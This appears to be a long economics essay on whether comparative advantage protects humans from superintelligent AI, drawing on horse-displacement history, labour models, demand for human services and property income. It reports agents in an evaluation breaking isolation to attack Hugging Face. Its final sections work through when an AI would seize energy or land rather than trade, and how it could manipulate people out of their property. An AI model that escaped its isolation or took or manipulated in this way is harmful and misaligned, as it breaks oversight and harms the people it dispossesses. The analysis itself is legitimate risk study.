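In one of Grace's examples, some ants keep aphids on similar terms, guarding them from predators and moving them between feeding places to collect their honeydew. If an AI kept people this way, they would survive as long as their product was worth their upkeep. But they would not have the right to refuse, and trade benefits both sides because each side has that right. People also have better reasons to keep bees than a superintelligence would have to keep people, because people cannot make honey without bees.

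### People who make others more productive

Some people might instead make working together easier. *Organizing Intelligence*, by three researchers at Google DeepMind, models every worker, human or AI, as having a set of task skills and a separate ability to coordinate, which includes communicating well and pursuing a common goal. In the model, better task skills raise a firm's output at any size, while better coordination lets the firm grow larger before extra workers get in one another's way. Firms can rent any number of identical AI copies at a fixed price, but the supply of people is fixed. Competition leaves firms with no profit.

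The paper's main example has six coders, six writers and two coordinators. Coders score 9 at coding and 1 at writing, and writers score the reverse. Coordinators score 1 at both coding and writing but 0.97 at coordination, where the others score 0.75. The table gives their pay as a multiple of the price of renting one AI copy.

| Abilities of the AI | Pay of coders and writers | Pay of coordinators |
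|---|---|---|
| No AI | 4.15 | 2.41 |
| Matches the average person working alone | 2.90 | 1.30 |
| Beats everyone at both tasks, average at coordination | 0.39 | 0.48 |

In the last row, the coordinators join teams of AI copies, while the coders and writers work in a small market of their own. The coordinators now earn more than the specialists, but less than half the price of an AI copy. Their purchasing power falls less than the table suggests, because the goods AI makes also become cheaper.

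The model does allow a person to earn more than the rental price of an AI that is better at every task, provided that the person coordinates much better than the AI. When the AI is equally good at both tasks, the paper's equations give the value of adding one person to an AI-only team of the best size, m, as

value in AI copies = (person's skill / AI's skill) + (person's coordination − AI's coordination) × ln(1 + m)

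where ln is the natural logarithm and the person's skill is the average over the two tasks. In another of the paper's simulations, the AI reaches a skill of 12 but has a coordination score of only 0.2, and its best team has 2.75 members (the model allows fractions). A coordinator with a skill of 1 and a coordination score of 0.9 is then worth 0.08 + 0.93, or slightly more than one AI copy.

The other workers in that simulation outnumber the coordinators ten to one. They have a skill of 6, six times the coordinators', but coordinate no better than the AI. Each is worth half a copy of the AI to the firm but can get the equivalent of a full copy's rent outside it, so they leave employment.

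An AI that coordinated well would take away the coordinators' advantage and could make other people a burden. In the main example, if the AI scores 10 on both tasks and 0.97 on coordination, its best team has about 57 copies. A coder has an average skill of 5 and a coordination score of 0.75, so the formula gives 0.5 − 0.22 × ln(58), or about −0.4. The team would produce less if the coder joined, even unpaid, just as the AI in the opening example lost money on a free worker.

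Such people may still find work in firms of their own. In the main example, when AI is better than everyone at both tasks and at coordination, the coders and writers keep their jobs in the small market but the coordinators lose theirs. The paper claims this only for an AI that has just become better than everyone, and does not consider further improvement. The result also depends on how little people can get elsewhere, which the example sets at a quarter of the price of an AI copy. If they can get the full price and the AI has a skill of 4, all twelve specialists lose their jobs at once when the AI's coordination score passes about 0.85.

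According to the paper, current AI systems still coordinate poorly. It cites a 2025 study by Cemri and colleagues in which teams of AI agents failed on 41% to 87% of tasks. It also cites an estimate by the philosopher Toby Ord, which implies that ten times as many agents produce only about three to five times the output, though this leaves out the value of finishing sooner. The paper also counts a July 2026 incident as a breakdown. During a cybersecurity evaluation, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another set up a message board, and about 700 of them attacked the AI company Hugging Face. The agents were not doing their assigned work, but they did organise a large joint effort without a human coordinator.

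Labour market evidence is mixed. The paper cites studies finding that junior employment in jobs exposed to AI has fallen while senior employment and pay have held steady or risen, as one would expect if experienced people coordinate better. But start-ups built around AI employ about 25% fewer people than comparable firms, and managers make up a smaller share of their staff.

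## Why horses were not protected

The cost of dealing with people could keep an AI from hiring them even if they asked for no pay. Working horses lost their place simply because their upkeep came to cost more than their work was worth. Critics of the argument that comparative advantage will protect humans often cite horses, because they had a comparative advantage in some kinds of work throughout.

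### The rise and fall of the working horse

For a long time, horses still had plenty of work despite new technology. A horse can tow about 50 times as much weight in a canal boat as it can pull in a cart, and some people in eighteenth-century England expected canals to reduce the number of horses in transport. Instead, cheaper transport led people to move far more goods. Railways did destroy the coach trade between Liverpool and Manchester, which fell from 29 daily coaches in early 1830 to one by 1833. But passengers and freight still had to reach the stations, and the number of horses working in transport quadrupled between 1851 and 1901, according to *Learning (more) from horse employment history*, a forum essay.

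The number of working horses in England peaked at 3.25 million in 1901, according to the economic historian Gregory Clark in *A Farewell to Alms* (2007). They ploughed fields, hauled wagons over short distances, worked in coal pits and carried armies. The internal combustion engine then took over these jobs, and by 1924 fewer than two million remained.

The American peak came later, in 1918, at 26.7 million farm horses and mules according to *Reshaping the Landscape* (Olmstead and Rhode, 2001). By 1960 the number had fallen by almost 90%. The table shows counts from *The Demographics of the U.S. Equine Population* (Kilby, 2007) alongside Olmstead and Rhode's estimates of tractors' share of pulling power on farms.

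| Year | Horses and mules | Tractors' share of farm pulling power |
|---|---|---|
| 1910 | 24.0 million | No estimate |
| 1920 | 25.2 million | 11% |
| 1930 | 18.9 million | 40% |
| 1940 | 13.9 million | 65% |
| 1950 | 7.6 million | 88% |
| 1960 | 3.1 million | 97% |

American towns replaced their horses before farms did. About 3.45 million horses lived outside farms in 1910, but only 380,000 did in 1925, after cars and trucks had spread. Farms took longer because early tractors could plough but could not weed between rows of growing crops. The Farmall of 1924 could do both, and rubber tyres, introduced in 1932, made tractors better at hauling. Even so, 53% of farms in 1940 had horses or mules but no tractor, while fewer than 5% had a tractor but no horses or mules.

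The last working horses and mules were mostly on small farms, many in the South, where a few acres of cotton or tobacco could not pay for a tractor. *The Use of Horses and Mules on Farms* (Csorba 1959), a US Department of Agriculture (USDA) study, reports that by 1956 about two-thirds of the farms that still worked their horses or mules did so on fewer than ten days a year.

Yudkowsky wrote in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* that Ricardo's law does not imply that horses will stay out of the glue factory once cars arrive. In the early decades, though, relatively few went to slaughter. The number of animals old enough to work kept rising until 1923, five years after the total population peaked, which means farmers were raising fewer foals. By Csorba's figures, federally inspected plants slaughtered only 6% of the animals that left farms in 1940, but 49% in 1956.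 Most of the meat went into dog and cat food.

Horse numbers were lowest in the 1950s, then recovered because people wanted horses for riding, racing and company. The size of the recovery is uncertain. A USDA survey found 5.3 million horses and similar animals in 1999, almost all of them recreational. An industry study estimated 9.2 million horses in 2003. Kilby considers it the most complete count, though the organisation behind it lobbies for horse owners and benefits from large numbers. USDA farm censuses, which miss many backyard horses, show a later decline, from 4.03 million horses and ponies in 2007 to 3.62 million in 2012.

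### A wage below the cost of feed

Clark explains the collapse by writing that every one of these horses could have stayed in work at some wage, but that wage would not have paid for their feed. The economist John Horton calls this "the parable of the horse". Economists usually doubt that technology causes lasting unemployment, because it has not done so among people, and Horton treats the horse as the one vivid exception.

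*Learning (more) from horse employment history* gives an example in which a horse has a comparative advantage but still does not survive. In a day, a horse can plough 1 acre or move 5 tons of goods one mile (5 ton-miles). A tractor can plough 5 acres or move 50 ton-miles. To plough an acre, the horse gives up 5 ton-miles and the tractor gives up 10, so the horse has the comparative advantage in ploughing. If the horse ploughs one acre, the tractor can spend a fifth of its day moving an extra 10 ton-miles.

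Suppose that carriers charge 10 cents a ton-mile and that a horse costs 70 cents a day to keep. Its ploughing is worth $1 a day to the farmer, so the farmer keeps the horse. High haulage prices then lead other farmers to buy tractors until competition cuts the rate to 6 cents. The horse's ploughing is now worth only 60 cents a day, so the farmer saves 10 cents a day by getting rid of it, even though its opportunity cost has not changed and it still has the comparative advantage in ploughing.

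This example shows that comparative advantage does not guarantee a living. The same essay uses it to answer the economic historian Joel Mokyr and two colleagues, who wrote in 2015 that the law of comparative advantage strongly suggests that most workers will still have useful tasks. The horse in the example also has a useful task, but the task does not earn it a living. In *On Comparative Advantage and AGI*, Charles Dillon makes the same point by citing the fall in horse numbers.

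Tractors also made feed cheaper. The price of hay fell by half between 1910 and 1930, and some readers of the essay asked why this did not save the horses. Smith answers in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* that the important costs were urban land for stables and people's time for care, not food. He says horses lost out because motor vehicles made it more profitable to use that land and time for something else.

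Horses left the towns quickly, which fits his account, although motor vehicles might have replaced them just as fast if stables had been cheap. Urban land cannot explain the decline of horses on farms, but the time spent caring for them may explain part of it. Farmers had to feed and clean a horse even on days when it did no work, whereas an idle tractor needed very little care. USDA estimated that in 1944 tractors saved farmers 940 million hours of field work and 760 million hours of animal care, compared with 1917–1921. Farmers still spent 792 million hours on horse care in 1944, or about 63 hours per animal.

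A working horse needed about three acres of crops a year, and in 1915 horses and mules ate the crops from 93 million acres. By 1960 they ate the crops from only 5 million. Farmers used the freed land to grow food and fibre for people, which almost certainly lowered crop prices, so horses lost their jobs while their food was getting cheaper. In Barnett's argument about wages, AI instead bids up the price of land, which raises the cost of living. If he is right, the value of people's work could fall while their food becomes more expensive.

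### Leontief's comparison

In 1966 the economist Wassily Leontief compared workers with horses, which were still indispensable in 1910, after decades of rapid technological progress, but obsolete fifty years later. He returned to the theme in 1982, when American unemployment was above 10% and each recession seemed to leave it higher than the last. Unemployment then fell and has generally stayed well below that level since. Most economists now reject the comparison.

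Critics of the comparison between horses and human workers have a good record, but so did people who expected horses to remain useful. Anyone in England who predicted the end of the working horse would have been wrong at every date up to 1900. In a 1915 booklet, a tractor maker still told farmers that they would always need some horses for light jobs. Farmers did need horses alongside the tractors of 1915, but manufacturers kept improving the tractors. If earlier technology did not reduce demand for a kind of worker, that is weak evidence about the effect of a technology that can do far more of the work.

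In *You are not a horse*, the economist Brian Albrecht objects that comparing humans to horses assumes its conclusion. If AI were a perfect substitute for human labour, he writes, any cost advantage would lead employers to use only AI, and the conclusion would be obvious. In his view, the argument rests entirely on the claim that AI will eventually be a perfect substitute. But farm records suggest that the pessimists may not need so strong an assumption. Tractors were far from perfect substitutes for horses when they took over most of the work, and horse-drawn planters still sowed about 12% of the corn and cotton acreage in 1956.

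### Horses were property

Horses did not trade. The farmer owned both the horse and the tractor, sold the crops and kept the profit. In Ricardo's example, the horse corresponds to the looms and wine presses, and the theorem does not guarantee that equipment gains from trade.

A LessWrong post on horses and comparative advantage says that Yudkowsky's remark about glue factories is true but may confuse people about what Ricardo showed. Ricardo's theorem covers only parties that can refuse to trade, and horses never chose to work for their owners and could not stop. The post concludes that the theory did not apply to horses, so it did not fail in their case.

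Yudkowsky gives a slightly different explanation. He argues that the theorem assumes every party continues to exist, but that paying horses enough hay to live on is not always profitable. Paying free workers without land or savings enough to live on can also be unprofitable. The post is right that horses are not evidence of what happens to trading parties who keep their own resources, but Yudkowsky is also right that efficient specialisation is no reason to expect an owner to keep a horse alive.

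Because horses owned nothing, they also had nothing to fall back on. A canal let a horse pull 50 times as much, but the gain went to owners and customers, and the horse still got only its upkeep. A free worker whose productivity had risen that much could have saved some of the proceeds and bought land or shares in a tractor company before demand for the work disappeared. Horses also had no control over how many foals were bred, so when demand for horses fell, their population soon fell too. People decide for themselves whether to have children, and a fall in wages does not reduce their numbers in the same way.

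Some American horses did live without employers. Herds descended from escaped animals graze on public land in the West, and Kilby reports that they can double in about five years because most of their ranges now have no natural predators. They live in something close to autarky and need no wage, so the tractor did them no harm. But they stay there only with human permission. The federal government caps the size of each herd, and it removed about 11,000 horses and burros from western ranges in the 2005 fiscal year. On the Atlantic barrier islands, building has taken over much of the horses' range. A 1926 estimate put 6,000 wild horses on one stretch of the North Carolina coast, but by 2007 only about a thousand seemed to remain on all the islands.

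People with secure land or savings are therefore much better off than a farm horse. People with neither are closer to the horse's position, and no employer has to feed them between jobs. The comparison would be closer still if an AI could ignore human property rights, because people, like wild horses, would then have no secure claim to their land.

### How well do tractors and AI replace the worker?

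Maxwell Tabarrok's blog post *What About The Horses* (2025) gives the fullest argument that people will not be displaced as horses were. He wrote it to answer readers of his earlier post, *AGI will not make labor worthless*.

He argues that engines were almost perfect substitutes for horses because they were roughly 100 times better at everything, and that AI will not be a perfect substitute for people. An AI might do the work of 1,000 programmers but only two economists. When relative abilities differ like this, each person who does the economics frees more AI time for programming, so people's physical output becomes more valuable as AI spreads. He supports this with estimates that the elasticity of substitution between more and less educated workers is just under 2. If that figure held for people and AI, then under the model used earlier for land, wages would rise with the supply of AI.

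Tabarrok does not claim that this is enough to keep wages up. People might produce more per hour but still earn less if AI made their products cheap enough. He thinks something similar happened to horses, whose work stayed the same while engines made food and transport cheap.

Several commenters on the LessWrong post *What About the Horses* questioned whether horses and engines were ever so interchangeable, since horses can reproduce, find their own food, recover from injuries and steer themselves. Olmstead and Rhode's account supports them. For decades many farmers used tractors for some tasks and horses for others, and in 1940 about four-fifths of the farms that had tractors also had horses or mules. Being better at some of the work delayed the horses' replacement but did not prevent it.

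The cost of using a machine for the horse's best task decided the outcome. One of Tabarrok's readers described an AI that runs on 10 watts and is twice as good as the best economists and 1,000 times as good as the best programmers. By Tabarrok's definition it is a very poor substitute for humans, because the exchange rate differs so much between the two jobs. But it would do an hour of the economist's work in half an hour, using 5 watt-hours, while the economist's body uses 100 watt-hours in an hour. If energy were the only limit on making more of these AIs, an hour of the economist's work would be worth a twentieth of the energy the economist's body uses in that time.

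The education estimates do not rule this out. They come from labour markets in which both kinds of worker are people, who need about the same amount of food and take about 20 years to raise. Another commenter observed that starting up a new AI worker takes minutes. Likewise, wherever engines had even a slight advantage, factories could produce more of them much faster than breeders could produce horses.

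If AI became a perfect substitute, this difference between people and horses would disappear by definition. This would be true whether or not AI owned itself, because relative ability does not depend on ownership.

### Tools that people can use

Tabarrok next argues that people, unlike horses, can use new technology. A farmer earns a good living although food is cheap because a tractor lets one person grow so much of it. He expects AI to produce many inventions that make human work more productive, and to bring more investment in the equipment people use. He also points out that wages rose over the past few centuries while the number of competing workers grew enormously, even though those workers were the closest possible substitutes for one another, since they were all human.

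Canals, railways and better implements raised the value of horses' work, but horses lost out when designers began to build for the tractor. New harvesting machines worked better when they drew power from a tractor's engine than when horses towed them, and by 1939 the tractor industry was larger than the rest of the farm equipment industry combined. Builders also stopped designing streets for horses. One reader of *Learning (more) from horse employment history* remarked that a rider now has nowhere to tie up a horse outside a supermarket. The reader suggested that people could be affected similarly, since someone whose job is mainly communicating with colleagues may become less productive once 99% of the colleagues are AIs, even if their ability is unchanged.

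People's ability to use tools helps them only while others find it profitable to make tools for them, and they may stop doing so if AI equipment earns a higher return.

The argument partly survives perfect substitution because, as Barnett accepts, wages can stay up if technology improves fast enough. But the history of competition among people is less reassuring than Tabarrok suggests, because low pay limits the number of human competitors but not the number of AIs. An AI that owned itself would weaken the argument further, since it would decide which inventions to pursue and might have little reason to develop equipment for people.

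### Who owns the machines

Horses did not own tractors or receive any income from them. Tabarrok expects people to own AI and to spend the profits partly on things that other people make or do. Farm machinery also made society richer, but most of the extra money went to consumer goods and services that horses could not supply. He argues that people are more adaptable and can move into whatever work the new spending creates. He also expects a growing share of income to go to the least automated services, as happens today with restaurants and health care.

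He says this would be undermined if people came to live mostly in virtual worlds and spent their money there on status goods that only AI can make, leaving little demand for human work.

Ownership protects people even if AI is a perfect substitute for them, because an owner's profits do not depend on anyone's wages. But a person without shares in AI companies gains only if the owners hire people, tax themselves or give money away. The owners' spending would not raise wages much if customers did not care whether a person or a machine did the work. One commenter imagined robots that look and feel exactly like people, do everything better and run on less than 100 watts. The commenter thought that the arguments about substitution and technology would then both fail, but that people would still have their capital, some customers who want a human, and laws that keep AI out of certain jobs.

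The recovery in horse numbers is a small example of such demand. People wanted the animals themselves, so it no longer mattered that machines could do the pulling. Horses did not have to own anything for this to happen, but their numbers came to depend on how many people could afford to keep them for pleasure.

The ownership argument depends on people owning the AIs. One commenter agreed with Tabarrok up to this point but objected that although people own AIs now, some AIs will eventually own themselves and perhaps one another. The income from those AIs would not go to people, who would then have to rely on the land, shares and other property they already held, and on the AIs not taking it.

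## Human customers and human owners

Tabarrok's answer to the comparison with horses relied on people owning AI and spending the profits on one another's work. In an earlier post, he had argued more broadly that workers have received 50–60% of all income for more than 200 years, although machines now do almost every task that people did in 1800. When farm machinery made food cheap, families spent the savings on clothes and cars, and the makers of those goods hired workers. Investors can also add machines much faster than the population grows, so people have stayed scarce and shared in the gains. He expects AGI to have similar effects.

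The economist Philip Trammell argues in Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026) that the long record of high wages would be a poor guide to the future if machines could make everything, including other machines. So far, every product has needed human work at some stage. In a June 2026 discussion with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Trammell said that capital receives only about half the income from American computers and electronics, counting the whole supply chain. If machines could make everything, firms would hire people only where they were cheaper than AI or where customers wanted a person to do the work.

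### Work that customers want a person to do

Trammell calls a good "human-intrinsic" if employing a person is part of what the customer wants. A concert by human performers is an example, even if robots could play just as well. Alex Imas, an economist and the director of AGI economics at Google DeepMind, uses the term "relational sector" in *What will be scarce?* (2026) for all work in which human involvement is part of the value. He includes teaching, nursing, therapy, childcare and hospitality as well as the arts.

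Imas expects this sector to grow as AI makes other goods cheap. About 40% of American workers farmed in 1900, and fewer than 2% do now. Food became cheaper, but people can only eat so much, so workers moved into factories and then into services. He cites a 2021 study by Diego Comin, Danial Lashkari and Martí Mestieri, which attributes more than three-quarters of such shifts to rising incomes and the rest to changing prices. In 2022 the richest fifth of American households spent about 4.3 times as much as the poorest fifth, and the gap was much wider for restaurant meals, entertainment and education. By his count, the sectors he has in mind already employ nearly 50 million Americans, though customers may not care whether a person does much of that work, such as updating a patient's records.

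This argument differs from Ricardo's because it relies on people having an absolute advantage. Even if AI is better at every other task, a machine cannot supply a human performance. The value of that advantage depends on how much customers will pay for the performance.

Suppose machines make everything except human-intrinsic services, which 100 million people provide. Total income is $10 trillion a year, nearly all of it from AI and other property, and everyone spends 5% of their income on these services. That comes to $500 billion, or $5,000 per worker. The table shows what could happen to their pay if total income grew tenfold. In the last two rows, some or all of the income goes to AIs that do not want human services.

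| Total income | Share that people receive | Share of people's income spent on human services | Pay per worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 trillion | 100% | 5% | $5,000 |
| $100 trillion | 100% | 5% | $50,000 |
| $100 trillion | 100% | 0.5% | $5,000 |
| $100 trillion | 10% | 5% | $5,000 |
| $100 trillion | 0% | None | $0 |

In the second row, pay rises as fast as the economy, although workers still receive only 5% of all income. Trammell expects that share to approach zero, but he takes no position on whether wages will rise. In the third row, people's taste for human services weakens as fast as their income grows, so pay stays the same.

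The 5% also depends on how many people own the wealth. Each owner would need to use one full-time worker if 100 million people owned it, but would have to find work for 10,000 if only 10,000 people did. In *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, Smith worries that a few owners of AI might become far richer than everyone else while most workers' pay rises only slightly. He presents this as a problem of inequality, but it could also reduce demand for human services.

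### What customers pay

Imas offers some evidence that people will pay for a human connection. In experiments he ran with Kristof Madarasz, people were willing to pay about twice as much for a product when they learned that a random group of others could not have it. With Graelin Mandel, he asked people to bid for art prints. A human-made print gained 44% in value if it was the only copy, but an AI-made print gained 21%. Imas thinks buyers see anything AI makes as easy to reproduce.

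These experiments measure the value of exclusivity, which a nurse or tutor provides by attending to one person at a time. They are less encouraging for people who sell many copies of the same thing. Imas told Patel that the price of the human-made print fell a lot when buyers learned there were 500 copies.

*Beauty Is Human* (2026) reviews experiments in which people rated the same paintings or music lower when told a machine had made it. In *Struggle Premium* (2026), 72.9% of respondents said they would pay more for human-made creative work, though they didn't have to spend any money. Columbia Business School describes research that found people valued human-made art more when the researchers contrasted it with AI art, but not when nobody mentioned AI. If that is right, the premium could become more common as AI-made goods do, because more buyers would have the comparison in mind.

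In a test with real money, Conlon and Schwardmann (*Creative destruction*, 2026) found no premium for human-designed games. They had 296 people design simple computer games with the help of an AI coding agent, then say how much they would pay to play games designed by others. The researchers also had an AI design games on its own, from a single prompt and without trying them out. On average, participants would pay $0.47 for the AI's games and $0.37 for the human-designed ones. Another 180 people with creative jobs, including game developers, designed games, and a separate group of 549 buyers valued these less than the AI's games.

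Some buyers knew who had designed each game and others did not. The AI's games were worth 6.8 cents more to buyers who did not know and 6.0 cents more to those who did, a gap that could easily be due to chance. Telling buyers that their money would go to the human designer made no difference either.

The results provide little evidence about nursing or live sport, because an AI wrote the code even for the human-designed games, buyers played each game for only about a minute, and they never met the designers. Conlon and Schwardmann accept that familiarity between makers and customers might produce a preference that labels did not.

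There is less evidence for services. Imas gives the example of Starbucks, which automated more of its coffee-making, concluded that this was a mistake, and is now hiring more baristas for each shop. That shows what one company believes its customers want at today's prices. Imas told Patel that economists lack the data to say which jobs are relational, or how much more customers would pay to keep a person doing them.

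### Will people keep buying?

Trammell begins with an example in which workers end up with nearly all the income. Let K be the quantity of machine-made goods that each person has and L the quantity of human services. A person's satisfaction is

u = 10 × (1 − e^(−K)) + (1 − e^(−L))

where e is about 2.718. Machine-made goods can provide up to 10 units of satisfaction and human services only 1, and each extra unit of either adds less than the one before. Market prices are proportional to the satisfaction that one more unit adds. If L stays at 1, workers receive about 9% of all spending when K is 1, 52% when K is 5 and 99% when K is 10. By then people have so many machine-made goods that another adds almost nothing, while human services are as scarce as ever.

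Trammell does not expect this to happen, mainly because companies and AIs will keep inventing new things to buy. People today spend almost nothing on singers because they can buy cars and smartphones instead, though an economist in Mongolia in the year 1000 could have argued that people would eventually have enough horses, cheese and yurts and would spend the rest of their money on singers. In the United States, wages in arts, entertainment and recreation come to less than 0.6% of national income. The original Coca-Cola's share of American soda sales fell from over 50% in 1940 to under 20% today, as new drinks took much of the growth in the market.

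Imas replies that machine-made goods replaced handmade ones when most households were too poor to pay extra for a person's work. He expects spending to move back toward human work once basic goods are cheap enough, and he points out that billionaires already spend heavily on handmade clothes and personal services. In a comment on the essay, Trammell objects that billionaires can buy only what exists now. He argues that watching the rich in medieval England would not have shown how an American on $40,000 a year spends money today, though both are far richer than the average medieval person.

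People also have limited time. In another of Trammell's examples, a person divides the day between machine-made entertainment and a human performer. If an hour of the machine-made entertainment is twice as satisfying, the person would turn down the performer even for free. The performer's work would then have no value to that customer, as in the earlier example of an AI that loses money on an unpaid worker. The objection is weaker when a person adds something to what a machine does. Imas imagines a doctor whose other tasks are all automated but who still delivers the diagnosis and supports the patient. A patient might pay for that, though it would take far less time than the doctor's present job.

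Even if most people kept their taste for human services, the owners who save the most might not share it. Trammell told Patel that people who never tire of accumulating capital will save more than others and so eventually hold most of the wealth. Patel gave the example of Mark Zuckerberg, who hires martial arts instructors but leaves most of his fortune in Meta, which uses it to build data centres. Imas answered that past industrialists eventually spent their money or gave it away, often to win admiration. Trammell thought that death and careless heirs had caused much of this dispersal, and that owners who lived much longer might keep accumulating.

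### Living on property

People who own enough property would not need anyone to buy their work. *Life after work* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) argues that full automation could push wages below subsistence while making most people much better off, because people also receive dividends, rent and government payments. The essay was written for Mechanize, a company whose stated goal is to bring about this future as soon as possible.

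The essay compares humanity's future position with that of Qatar's citizens, who are about 6% of the country's workforce and live well from the work of the migrants who make up the rest. The minimum pension for citizens is over $5,700 a month, and they can retire at 50. According to the essay, if American output and tax revenue grew tenfold, the government could lower the retirement age to 18 and pay every adult more than $150,000 a year.

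Qatari citizens receive these benefits because of their citizenship, and the migrants who do most of the work do not qualify. Similarly, if AIs did the work, people would be comfortable as long as they kept their claims on the output, even if they were not good at any task.

Barnett and colleagues accept that people who own almost nothing might lead dreary lives or even starve. They consider this unlikely in rich democracies, where social spending has grown from less than 10% of national income in the early twentieth century to between 15% and 35% today. They also argue that the rich would have abolished progressive income taxes long ago if they controlled politics. But those welfare systems grew while governments and employers needed people's work. *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI*, a forum post, argues that AI that replaces workers will weaken society's incentive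 to care about people. If so, the past growth of welfare spending is weaker evidence that an economy that does not need workers would support them.

A small amount of capital might be enough to live on if returns were high. At 30% a year, $1,000 would become about $13,800 in ten years. Trammell told Patel that for this reason a little saving could help many people even without redistribution. High returns would not help people who start with nothing or who have to spend the $1,000 on food in the first year.

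The kind of assets people own also matters. Barnett and colleagues count houses among the assets that would provide for most families, but Patel doubts that an ordinary house would gain much value from AI, because its value comes mainly from being near other people. Land that AI could use might gain a great deal, as the argument about rents suggests. People in poor countries often own little property of either kind and few shares in the companies that make AI or its hardware. Trammell suggested that their governments buy shares through national funds or subsidise citizens who buy them.

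Imas favours giving people capital over sending them cheques, because an official who controls the cheques could stop them. A shareholder has a property right, which is harder to cancel.

The protection people get from owning property is separate from comparative advantage. Ricardo's theorem concerns what people produce and exchange, so it covers a worker who owns nothing but not a landlord who produces nothing. Property income can support someone whose work is worthless, but only as long as the courts, or whoever has the power to overrule them, uphold that person's ownership.

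### An AI that owns itself

Smith worries that AI might come to own its means of production. The more it owned, the less income people would get from AI. Suppose an AI does $100 of work a day. The chips it uses cost $50 to rent, and the land and electricity cost $30. People own whatever the AI does not.

| What the AI owns | People receive | The AI keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $100 | $0 |
| Itself | $80 | $20 |
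| Itself and its chips | $30 | $70 |
| Itself, its chips, its land and its power supply | $0 | $100 |

In the first row, people receive everything the AI earns and can spend it on one another's services.

An AI that owned only itself could keep the $20 left after its costs. If copying an AI were free and the copies competed for work, they would bid the price of a day's work down toward its $80 cost, and each would keep almost nothing. The owners of the chips, land and electricity would still receive their $80, and customers would pay less. An AI would therefore gain little by owning itself unless copies were hard to make or agreed not to undercut one another.

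The AI gains much more once it owns the chips. If it buys them at a fair price, the sellers are no poorer at first, because they can invest the money elsewhere, but they become poorer if they spend it. For example, someone with $200,000 invested at 5% who spends $20,000 a year will run out in about 14 years. If the AI got the chips without payment, through a law or a threat, the owners would lose their income at once.

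An AI that owned all its inputs would be a separate trading party, like Portugal in Ricardo's example. People would receive nothing from its work unless it chose to buy from them. It would have no obvious reason to pay extra to deal with people. Imas told Patel that he had "absolutely no prior that it would prefer to deal with humans". Without that preference, people would have to offer something the AI could buy for less than it would cost to make, even after counting the cost of dealing with them.

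They could still buy services from one another, but this would not pay for machine-made goods. Suppose people spend a share h of their income on one another's work and the rest on goods from AIs. Their total income is then

people's income = (income from property + sales to AIs) / (1 − h)

With $9.5 trillion of property income, no sales to AIs and h at 5%, this gives the $10 trillion in the earlier example. If h rose to 50%, the total would rise to $19 trillion, because people would spend more of the money on each other's services before it went to the AIs. But if people had no property income and sold nothing to AIs, their total would be zero, however much they valued one another's services. They would need land to feed themselves without the AIs.

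People's pay could keep rising even while AIs came to own most of the wealth. Suppose people and AIs each start with half of it, and human wealth grows by 5% a year while AI wealth grows by 10%. After 50 years people would own about 9% of the total, but that would be more than 11 times what they started with. If they spent a constant share of it on one another's work, their pay would also have risen 11-fold. But AI wealth would have grown 117-fold, and AIs could outbid people for land.

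## Whether a stronger party trades or takes

An AI that no court or army can restrain could take land instead of outbidding people and paying for it. Ricardo's theorem does not show that such an AI would do better to trade, because the theorem compares trade only with self-sufficiency.

*Why comparative advantage does not help horses* points out that people under a conqueror may face death if they refuse an offer. They would accept almost any terms to survive, so an AI that wanted their work would not have to leave them any gain.

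### A chance of 1 in 50,000

*Comparative and absolute advantage in AI*, the forum post with the hamburgers and cat videos, also calculates what the AI could gain by theft. A person uses 10,000 joules to make a video that the AI can make with 20. Someone who makes 100 videos a day therefore uses a million joules, enough for the AI to make 50,000. Supposing that the universe will last only for that day, the post claims that the AI would try to seize the energy even with a 1 in 50,000 chance of success, when an attempt would yield one video on average.

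This figure leaves out what the AI would lose by trying. In the post's example, trade saves the AI 10 joules on each video it buys, so buying 100 videos saves 1,000 joules, enough to make 50 more. If an attempt ends the trade whether or not it succeeds, the AI should try only if its chance of success is better than 50 in 50,000, or 1 in 1,000. So trade protects people only against an AI that is almost certain to fail.

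The post adds that the AI would accept even worse odds if it became more efficient or if history lasted longer. The claim about efficiency is right. If the AI became ten times better at both goods and prices stayed the same, the stolen energy would give it 500,000 videos, while trade would still be worth only 50 a day, so the break-even chance would be 1 in 10,000. The claim about time depends on what happens after a failed attempt. If people never trade with the AI again, a longer history raises the gain from success and the loss from failure in the same proportion, and the break-even chance stays the same. If they resume trading the next day, the AI risks only one day's trade to win the energy of every later day, so a longer history lowers the break-even chance.

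People could do more to deter the AI by making it pay for a failed attempt. If its chance of success is p, the loss that would just deter it, in videos, is

loss = (p × 50,000 − 50) / (1 − p)

| AI's chance of success | Loss that would deter it, in videos |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0 |
| 1 in 10 | 5,500 |
| 1 in 2 | 49,900 |
| 9 in 10 | 449,500 |
| Certain | No loss is enough |

If an AI has an even chance of successfully taking what it wants, the penalty for failing has to be about as large as the prize to deter it. If its chance is 9 in 10, the penalty has to be about nine times as large as the prize, which may be more than the AI has to lose.

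Strong countries often trade with weak ones they could invade, but the post gives several reasons why this is a poor guide to AI. Countries very rarely have an absolute advantage in everything, let alone one as large as a far more capable AI would have. Most of what an invader could gain is a population and its infrastructure, which take time and effort to rebuild and control. Wars also damage the invader, and its government has to persuade its elites and public to support them. An AI that only wanted the energy would have no use for the population, and a single AI would have nobody to persuade.

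Even an AI that wanted trading partners would not have to choose people. It could get rid of them, use the land and energy that had supported them to build more productive partners, and trade with those. People treat other species similarly when they clear a forest to build homes. The AI would not have to use force, either. It might persuade people to make one bad bargain after another, or sell them something addictive, until they owned almost nothing. Every exchange would respect their property rights, but they would still lose the land and tools they need to be able to refuse a trade.

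### While people can punish theft

Henry Thompson asks when an AI that cares nothing for people would stop short of taking everything they have. His superintelligence wants to make paperclips and needs zinc, which people own. He goes through four cases, each putting people in a weaker position than the last. The Marginal Revolution blog post *Some Economics of Artificial Super Intelligence* (2025) brought an earlier version of his paper to a wider audience and described it as a welcome part of a growing literature, though not the final word.

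In the first case, governments can still punish the AI. Suppose it would gain 100 by stealing zinc and 20 by buying it. If it steals and people respond, they recover the zinc and the AI loses 50, for instance through fines, limits on its electricity and compute, or the loss of its internet access. People lose 60 from the theft if they do nothing and 40 if they respond. They would therefore respond, so the AI, expecting this, buys the zinc.

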